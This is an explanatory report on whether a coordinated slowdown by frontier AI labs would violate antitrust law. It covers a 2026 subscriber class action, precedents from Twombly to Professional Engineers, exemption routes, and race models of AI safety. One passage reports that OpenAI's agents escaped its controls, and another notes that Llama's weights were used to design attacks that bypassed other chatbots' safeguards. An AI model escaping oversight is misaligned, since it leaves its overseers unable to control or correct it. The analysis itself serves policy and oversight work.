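SpaceXAI asked the judge to separate its part of the case and tried to invoke an arbitration clause, which the subscribers opposed in late October (Koenig (2026)). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton (2026)) reports that the judge refused on 16 November to separate the claims. The refusal matters financially because each member of an antitrust conspiracy can be liable for the damage all of them caused, but it has no bearing on whether there was a conspiracy. Reports up to early December mention no ruling on whether the complaint states a valid claim.

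### Did the companies agree on anything?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. If four companies slow down for their own reasons, they do not violate it, even if each knows what the others are doing. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone and internet customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but each could have had its own reasons, and the Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement.

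The customers in *Twombly* had also quoted part of a phone executive's remarks to the press, and the Court noted that the trial judge could read the full articles. If the judge in the subscribers' case reads the executives' full statements of 12 September, the defendants will probably benefit. Amodei described coordination as a future step that would need government support. Altman's only specific promise was about evaluators, who do not by themselves slow development. Neither his post nor Musk's named a date, a compute limit or a model that his company would hold back. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

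The subscribers can rely on an older case, *Interstate Circuit* (1939). The manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and demanded restrictions on cheaper cinemas. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it together. The Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and took part. Amodei's essay was also an open proposal to competitors, and three of them responded within hours. But the distributors then changed their contracts, so the subscribers need to find a comparable change in what the laboratories did.

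The plaintiffs now have some evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. At the end of November, Amodei wrote in a post, quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Each company has its own explanation. OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls, and it had already paused some training before Amodei published his essay. Anthropic said it wanted to improve the model's security and alignment.

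The subscribers can answer by citing the July statement. If competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, a laboratory that slowed down in the autumn may have done so because its competitors had indicated that they would too. This is a fair inference, but the summer's security incidents gave each laboratory a new reason to slow down alone. Internal messages would be better evidence, but the subscribers will probably get them only if the judge lets the case proceed.

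The FTC could act even if nobody had accepted Amodei's proposal, because it can challenge an invitation to collude. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts. The chief executive of Valassis had used a call with investors to signal to the company's only major competitor how their price war could end. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the law the FTC used in that case.

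### Asking the government for a slowdown

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, lets companies jointly ask the government for rules that would hurt their competitors or customers. In the first case, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws against the trucking industry, and the Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply. Amodei's calls for legislation and a joint request for an exemption are therefore probably protected.

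The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby the government, but it doesn't protect a private agreement that serves the same purpose. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that their boycott was illegal per se, even though they wanted the city to change its law and poor defendants might have benefited. If AI laboratories agreed to stop training models until Congress passed a safety law, a judge could make the same distinction between lobbying and withholding a service.

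The companies also cannot get this protection by sending their request to a private standards body. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted that code as law, but the Court refused immunity because the association was not a legislature. A safety body run by AI laboratories would have the same problem, even if governments later copied its rules.

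### Is a slower pace a limit on output?

The per se rule usually prohibits competitors from agreeing to make less of something. How it applies to AI development is less obvious, because a company can develop models more slowly while serving more users. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory uses 600 units of compute for training and 400 for its chatbot. If an agreement caps training at 400 units and the laboratory moves the other 200 to the chatbot, the chatbot can answer 50% more questions, but the laboratory's next model will arrive later.

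The subscribers would argue that they pay for improvement as well as answers, and someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot probably does expect it to get better. Antitrust law supports them in principle, since companies compete on quality and innovation as well as quantity. A judge who counted only the number of answers would miss the competition that laboratories themselves consider most important.

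Lawyers quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about the legal risk of an agreed slowdown. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the laboratories have created a problem for themselves by describing the plan as a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects such an agreement as an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs.

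Lawrence's claim about output depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a pause costs users six months of progress, while a serious accident would stop progress for ten years. The pause increases expected progress only if it reduces the probability of an accident by more than five percentage points:

break-even reduction in risk = months lost to the pause ÷ months lost to an accident = 6 ÷ 120 = 5%

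The calculation includes only lost progress. If the accident also killed people, a smaller reduction in risk could still justify the pause. Most of the case for slowing down concerns harm to the public, including people who have never used a chatbot. American courts seldom accept preventing such harm as a defence to an agreement that weakens competition.

His ancillary-restraints argument requires an actual joint project. If several laboratories built a shared test for dangerous capabilities, a promise not to release the tested models until the results came back might be ancillary to that project. A promise simply to train less would not be ancillary, because there would be no joint project for it to support.

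### Safety as an excuse

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is probably the hardest precedent for the laboratories. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without requiring the government to prove that the structures would be safe. It held that the rule of reason allows a defendant to argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition is harmful. It said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

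An AI slowdown differs from the engineers' case in two important ways. First, engineers work under state licences, and the victims of a collapsed bridge can sue. A laboratory that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for even a fraction of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. Second, the engineers suppressed price competition for ordinary work, whereas the laboratories would limit a particular kind of research for a limited period.

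These differences strengthen the case for a government limit more than the case for a private one. The Court rejected the engineers' defence because it held that Congress, rather than competitors, should decide where competition is too dangerous, not because the danger of collapsed bridges was small enough to tolerate. Congress can make that decision about AI too.

The laboratories might do better arguing that a shared safety standard helps customers choose. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court required a fuller analysis of limits on dentists' advertising, partly because patients have trouble judging the quality of dental care. Chatbot users similarly can't inspect a model's training or tell how it would behave if it escaped its controls. A standard that lets buyers compare risks could therefore improve competition. This argument is much harder to make for a ban on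 better models that includes those that pass every test.

According to Holland & Knight, a promise to slow development together invites the per se rule, while joint safety research in which each company keeps its own timetable is more likely to get the rule of reason. Courts have usually been reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar type of agreement without studying its effects, and few agreements between competitors have resembled an AI slowdown, so the laboratories might escape the per se rule. They might still lose, because they compete closely, they have a large combined share of the chatbot business, and *Professional Engineers* would exclude their main justification.

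### Two pollution cases from the car industry

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing equipment that reduced exhaust and other emissions. They had shared patents without royalties and agreed that none of them would seek publicity for solving the problem first. According to the complaint, they also agreed in 1961 to delay installing one device outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

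The companies settled that autumn without admitting a violation. The consent decree barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls and from exchanging certain confidential technical information. The case shows what the department was willing to challenge, but it has little force as a precedent because there was no trial.

The European Commission reached a full decision in a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. This removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never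 before treated a limit on technical development alone as a cartel.

An AI slowdown seems to be the opposite of both cases, because the car makers delayed a technology that protected the public and the laboratories would delay one that may endanger it. Roger Alford, a former Antitrust Division official, similarly said in Clubic that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose laboratories to claims that they had conspired to limit quality, but an agreement to deploy such measures would not.

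But a badly designed pause could reduce competition on safety the way the car makers did. Suppose four laboratories agree not to release stronger models until 1 July. A laboratory that solves an important safety problem in March still has to wait until July, so it gains little by solving it early. If each laboratory could release its model as soon as it passed a published test, each would have a reason to finish its safety work before the others. The second design would still raise antitrust questions, but it would preserve competition on safety.

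The Commission told the German car makers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue and on quality standards for the fluid. A common filler neck let each company build a better system, while agreed tank sizes and refill distances limited how good the systems could be.

### What a delay costs a subscriber

The subscribers suing the four laboratories have one clear advantage over those who sued Microsoft because they bought directly from the alleged conspirators. The rule against indirect purchasers therefore does not block their damages claim. Lower quality caused by an agreement between competitors is also the kind of injury antitrust law is meant to prevent.

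The subscribers will have more trouble proving the amount of their damages. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, before a delay could have had much effect on the products they use. An injunction requires only a threat of injury, but to recover damages they would have to prove an actual loss and separate the effect of the agreement from delays that each company would have chosen anyway.

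Suppose OpenAI had planned to release a model in January. Its own safety tests would have delayed the release until March, but an agreement with competitors delays it until June. Only the three months of delay caused by the agreement count toward damages. If the new model is worth an extra $2 a month to each of 10 million subscribers, and the subscription price would not have changed, the subscribers lose $60 million, which antitrust law triples to $180 million. But if OpenAI would have charged $2 more a month for the better model, the subscribers have lost nothing.

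A $2 difference would also be hard to measure. Economists could survey subscribers or see how many upgraded after earlier releases, but a new model affects a programmer very differently from someone who asks for recipes. The defendants could use this variation to argue that the subscribers should not sue as a single class.

### What laboratories can share

In 2014 the FTC and the US Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the policy covers technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. The antitrust risk increases as companies move from sharing facts about dangers to agreeing on what each will build.

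| Form of cooperation | Main antitrust risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents and security flaws | They may reveal unreleased products | Share the flaw and leave out release plans |
| Shared safety tests | The authors may favour their own models | Publish the methods and use independent scorers |
| Published standards | Members may exclude or boycott outsiders | Let anyone contribute, and let each company decide whether to adopt them |
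| Agreed release dates | Companies stop competing on timing | Let each company set its own dates |
| Agreed compute caps | Companies stop competing on development | Have the government set any cap |

Even the first three forms of cooperation can exclude competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. It also describes Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members received exclusive access to a version of the model, and an article in ProMarket argued that this arrangement might violate section 1. A security company left out of such a group could lose customers to the members, even if the group had good reasons to limit its size.

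Evaluators present a less obvious risk. A laboratory can admit them without consulting anyone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, but an organisation that works inside several laboratories will learn each one's training schedule and release plans. An evaluator who told one company that its competitor would be late could help the two coordinate without meeting. Separate teams and strict limits on what evaluators may pass on would reduce this risk without stopping them from reporting dangers to the public or the government.

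### Ways to make a slowdown lawful

The Justice Department's business review procedure is the quickest place to start. Companies describe a proposed arrangement, and the department states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concern. But the department can later change its position, and a favourable letter does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

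General guidelines would have similar limits. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in 2026. The old guidelines normally protected collaborations whose members had a combined share of no more than 20% of any affected market. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) urged the agencies to restore that protection, but it would hardly help the four defendants. In the Texas case, SpaceXAI itself put OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at 80%.

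The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures in research, production or standards development. If the participants notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. A joint laboratory for testing dangerous models could fit the Act well. However, the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so a cap on the compute each laboratory uses to train its own models would probably be excluded.

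Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise competitors to make voluntary agreements that help meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence to antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate pandemic medical supplies in 2020. Presidents have mostly used the law to increase production, so using it for a slowdown would be unusual. The president would also have to find that there is a danger, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

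A statute that limited each laboratory directly would be the strongest solution, because the laboratories would not need to agree with one another and the law would also bind those that preferred not to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective way to pace development. In a second essay at the end of November, he proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and government power to block training or release. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause.

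If Congress sets a compute limit by law or gives the decision to an independent agency, competitors have little to negotiate. If it tells the laboratories to write the limits themselves, they will need an express antitrust exemption and someone to supervise them. Without supervision, the largest companies could choose limits that they can easily meet but a smaller company cannot.

In the EU, Article 101(3) allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies and prove it if challenged.

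In 1999, the European Commission approved a fairly similar agreement. Manufacturers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe had agreed to stop making the least energy-efficient models. The Commission found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and estimated that the benefit to society from lower emissions was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. This reasoning is more favourable to a safety agreement than *Professional Engineers*, because the Commission gave weight to harm suffered by people outside the transaction.

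The AI laboratories would find it harder than the washing-machine makers did to prove the benefits of their agreement. Engineers could measure a washing machine's electricity use, but nobody can reliably estimate how much a six-month pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The laboratories would also have to show that separate decisions or government rules could not achieve the same result. The last condition, that enough competition must remain, would also be difficult to meet, because a slowdown works best if every important laboratory joins, and that leaves the least competition in development. The companies could still compete on price, reliability and features, as the washing-machine makers did, but the Commission would have to decide whether that was enough.

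### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to help laboratories talk to one another, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), those conversations would include joint limits on the pace of development. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption before building public confidence. Both may be right, because they were discussing different things. OpenAI can admit evaluators without an exemption, but four laboratories that agree on a compute cap probably need one.

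The request later became broader. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. An executive waiver would give them limited protection, because federal agencies can decline to sue but cannot cancel the right of states and customers to do so. Only Congress can cancel that right, apart from special powers it has already granted, such as those in the Defense Production Act.

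Officials have been sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leaders would protect themselves from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. This suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on training could preserve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead over their competitors. But it could also hurt the two companies by giving foreign competitors, or American companies that refused to join, time to overtake them.

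Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument is persuasive for shared tests and incident reports. It doesn't resolve the hardest case, where each laboratory would prefer to slow down but fears that its competitors would overtake it if it did. Kanter thinks companies can make safe products without coordinating, but the employees who signed the July statement evidently doubted it.

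### A lawsuit that wants development to stop

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX entities in a California state court. The groups, which include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, want the companies to stop developing and deploying new models until safety measures catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business are also defendants in the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

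The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which, despite its name, covers many unlawful or unfair business practices unrelated to antitrust. Their complaint lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the unlawful practices (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). They also allege a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or property. No court had ruled on these claims by 13 November.

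The nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property, and they say the danger forced them to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a case where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits will probably have more difficulty persuading a judge to supervise AI development across several companies, especially while Congress is considering what to do.

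The two lawsuits conflict less than they appear to, because the subscribers object to a private agreement, while the nonprofits want a judge to impose a halt. A company that obeys a court order has not conspired with the other companies that must obey it. A settlement would be riskier, because if all the defendants negotiated a common pause with the nonprofits, the subscribers could argue that it was the same agreement they object to. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that an antitrust plaintiff can challenge a settlement between drug companies that delays a competing product, so a pause would not be automatically protected from antitrust claims just because it settled a lawsuit.

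A state could avoid the problem of a joint settlement by suing one lab at a time. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending when the nonprofits sued. After Florida's filing, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called for AI policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

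## Does market concentration help or hinder the oversight of frontier AI?

Somebody has to check that laboratories obey any limit on AI development, whether it comes from a court, a statute or a voluntary agreement. That may be easier if only a few companies supply chips and compute. Antitrust law pushes towards more suppliers and easier switching, so a successful case could make AI development harder to supervise, but it could also make regulators less dependent on the companies they oversee.

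### Compute as a checkpoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the first full account of how governments could supervise AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. Outsiders can detect such a site, suppliers can refuse to serve a customer, and both can measure how much compute the customer has. The supply chain is also concentrated, with a single Dutch company, ASML, making the machines that print the most advanced chips.

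Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the identity of large customers and report large training runs to a regulator. Chip makers and resellers could record each transfer of an advanced chip in an international registry, which would help auditors trace smuggled ones. If a laboratory broke the rules, the regulator could order its cloud provider to cut off its compute. They would leave that decision to the regulator, because a cloud company loses revenue when it turns a customer away. They also discuss chips that stop working without a valid licence, but warn that hackers could abuse the off switch.

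According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a cloud company can probably use billing records and basic hardware data to work out how much compute a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running one. These records can reveal a large training run, but without access to the customer's code and data, the company can't currently verify what the model learned from or whether the developer ran a promised safety test.

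The companies in the best position to check a laboratory often own part of it, compete with it or, like Google, run it themselves. Heim and colleagues want reporting duties to cover compute that a company uses itself, which would close a loophole. But a company that reports on its own laboratory still has a reason to leave things out.

Antitrust remedies would probably not change the most concentrated parts of the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) compares the layers on a concentration index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores about 1,410, memory chips 4,174, chip packaging 8,100 and lithography, ASML's business, 10,000. The model layer scores about 500 by company but more than 5,000 by country, roughly what two countries with equal shares would score. A few cooperating governments could therefore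 supervise most frontier development, even if many companies took part.

### How a race reduces safety

Laboratories might also take fewer risks if there were fewer of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

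Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so it costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

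safety level = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the consequences of winning carelessly.

The result changes if every team's capability is public, because the leading team can then be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race where *e* is 1 and μ is 3, so capability matters more than risk-taking.

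| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

Adding teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

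The model assumes a single race with one winner, one choice of safety level and no regulator. In practice, laboratories release AI models repeatedly and overtake one another. A later model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), divides the race into rounds in which each developer chooses between slow, costly, safe work and faster, unsafe work. However, only the unsafe developer bears the risk, so this model leaves out a catastrophe that harms everyone.

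Other critics doubt that rivals have to race at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing reduces safety but denies that it serves a competitor's own interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-player model in which self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium. These objections weaken the claim that racing is inevitable, but they don't show that laboratories under commercial pressure will slow down.

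*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a race among today's AI laboratories in which each gains commercially by arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. In one example, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule on the share of compute they devote to research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from another group's scenario, so the results do not estimate the actual danger.

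Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, if the total danger at a given research share does not depend on that number. But restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, which supports a common rule more than it supports mergers. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing five well-informed teams to two still leaves a 30% risk in the example above.

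The number of laboratories may also matter less than how far apart they are in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position influenced how much risk it took. This finding is weak evidence about laboratories because it came from exploratory analysis of a short game with only private risk. If it does hold for them, a market of only two firms, with one far behind the other, could still be dangerous.

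Formal models give conflicting results on whether secrecy makes AI development safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability, but Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Both effects are plausible. A laboratory may cut corners if it sees that a rival is close, but if it sees nothing, it can't tell whether the rival is keeping a promise to slow down. Confidential reports could let a regulator check this without showing rivals each other's plans.

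### How concentration weakens oversight

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek accept that competition can lead developers to neglect safety, but point out that a dominant company can use its monopoly profits to build more powerful models sooner. That effect is probably weaker now than it looked in 2023, because competing laboratories have raised tens of billions of dollars without monopoly profits.

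The concern that concentration gives companies political influence remains strong. A company with more at stake can spend more on lobbying, and complicated rules may burden its smaller rivals more. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds that economic power gives companies influence over which issues legislators consider, though much of its evidence concerns corporate lobbying in general. Competitors can also lobby together, as AI companies did when they sought an antitrust exemption in 2026.

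Dependence on one supplier also makes failures more serious. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of a widely used medical model whose flaw leads to the same wrong diagnosis in many places. A regulator might hesitate to suspend the model if customers could not easily switch, and the decision would be much harder if 80% of hospitals used it than if 20% did. Having five models would not help much if they all ran in the same data centre.

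Several independent developers can also watch one another. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police each other and set minimum standards. Each would have a financial reason to object to another's recklessness. Such an insurer would raise the same antitrust questions as other cooperation between laboratories.

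Voluntary arrangements of this kind are a weak substitute for regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

Critics of concentration also see a use for bottlenecks in regulation, one that does not require protecting the companies that control them. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that making cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do could force the providers to screen those customers. Vipra and Korinek would keep the market open to new entrants while holding the most capable models to safety standards like those for public utilities.

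### What each remedy would do

The table compares how antitrust remedies might affect the supervision of a dangerous project.

| Remedy | Who could see it? | Who could stop it? | Who could verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive compute contracts | Each cloud company sees its own part | A regulator whose order binds every cloud | Clouds with no stake in the laboratory |
| Open interfaces | Providers, while they serve the customer | A regulator, with less disruption to users | Outside testers, who can compare models more easily |
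| Sale of a cloud company's laboratory | The cloud, now as an outside supplier | The cloud or a regulator | The cloud, with less reason to hide problems |
| Compulsory access through an API | The developer that hosts the model | The developer, by closing an account | Outside researchers, within the access they receive |
| Compulsory release of a model's weights | Nobody reliably | Nobody, once copies spread | Anyone can test the original, but not every altered copy |

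A ban on exclusivity creates a reporting problem that regulators can fix. Suppose cloud companies must report training runs above 100 units of compute. A laboratory that needs 120 units can rent 40 from each of three companies, and none of them has to report it. If each company must instead report every customer using more than 10 units, the regulator can add the three figures together.

Open interfaces and switching rules, like those for cloud services in Britain and Europe, make it easier for a hospital to leave an unsafe provider, but also for a customer banned by one provider to move to another. A suspension order therefore has to apply to every provider, and the customer needs a way to appeal, because a mistaken order would shut the customer out of the whole market.

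The effect of a forced sale depends on where the court divides the company. Vipra and Korinek suggest, as a last resort, barring investors in frontier laboratories from investing in compute suppliers. That would separate the suppliers, which hold records about the laboratories, from the laboratories themselves. Splitting one laboratory into two would instead add a competitor to the race, and both successors might keep the same dangerous model. Before the sale takes effect, a court would need to decide who receives the model's weights and who must secure them.

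Compulsory sharing can mean handing over data, providing access to a model through an API, or releasing the model's weights. Under the Google search judgment, competitors that meet standards recommended by a technical committee receive search data but not a Google model. A developer that provides access through an API can log requests and refuse dangerous ones, so an order requiring access should preserve those powers. The developer permanently loses them if it releases the weights.

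Gan finds that openness could improve safety. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in his model all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. Gan's model also concerns loss of control, so it leaves out misuse by people who download an AI system.

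### Competing firms and uncontrolled copies

Five laboratories that keep their weights secure and report their training runs may be easier to supervise than one that publishes its weights. Market-share figures would show the single laboratory as a monopoly, but thousands of people could be running and altering its model. Sastry and colleagues point out that running one copy takes relatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find every copy.

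Releasing a model's weights can also weaken other companies' safeguards. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the weights of Meta's Llama to design attacks that got around the safety restrictions in ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Cloud companies could still notice someone running an open model at a very large scale, but a small, harmful use might never appear in their records.

More firms create more targets for theft. If each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 5% with one laboratory and 23% with five. But a sole laboratory might attract more attackers, so its risk could be higher than 5%. Security requirements therefore matter whether the market has one firm or five.

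### Rules that survive a change of supplier

A 2022 rule requiring Microsoft to report OpenAI's training runs would not have covered the computing capacity OpenAI later obtained from Google and Oracle. The rule would have kept working if it had instead applied to anyone training a model above a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses such a threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whoever supplied the chips.

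The developer should report its total and each supplier its share, so that a regulator can compare them. If a court orders a sale, the reporting duty should pass to the buyer. A chip registry can work the same way if it covers every manufacturer and tracks each advanced chip from owner to owner.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability and that some specialised models need relatively little. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or exceeded American models with a fraction of the resources. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can also cover more and more ordinary businesses. Regulators therefore need to revise the threshold regularly and require reports when a model below it shows a dangerous capability in testing.
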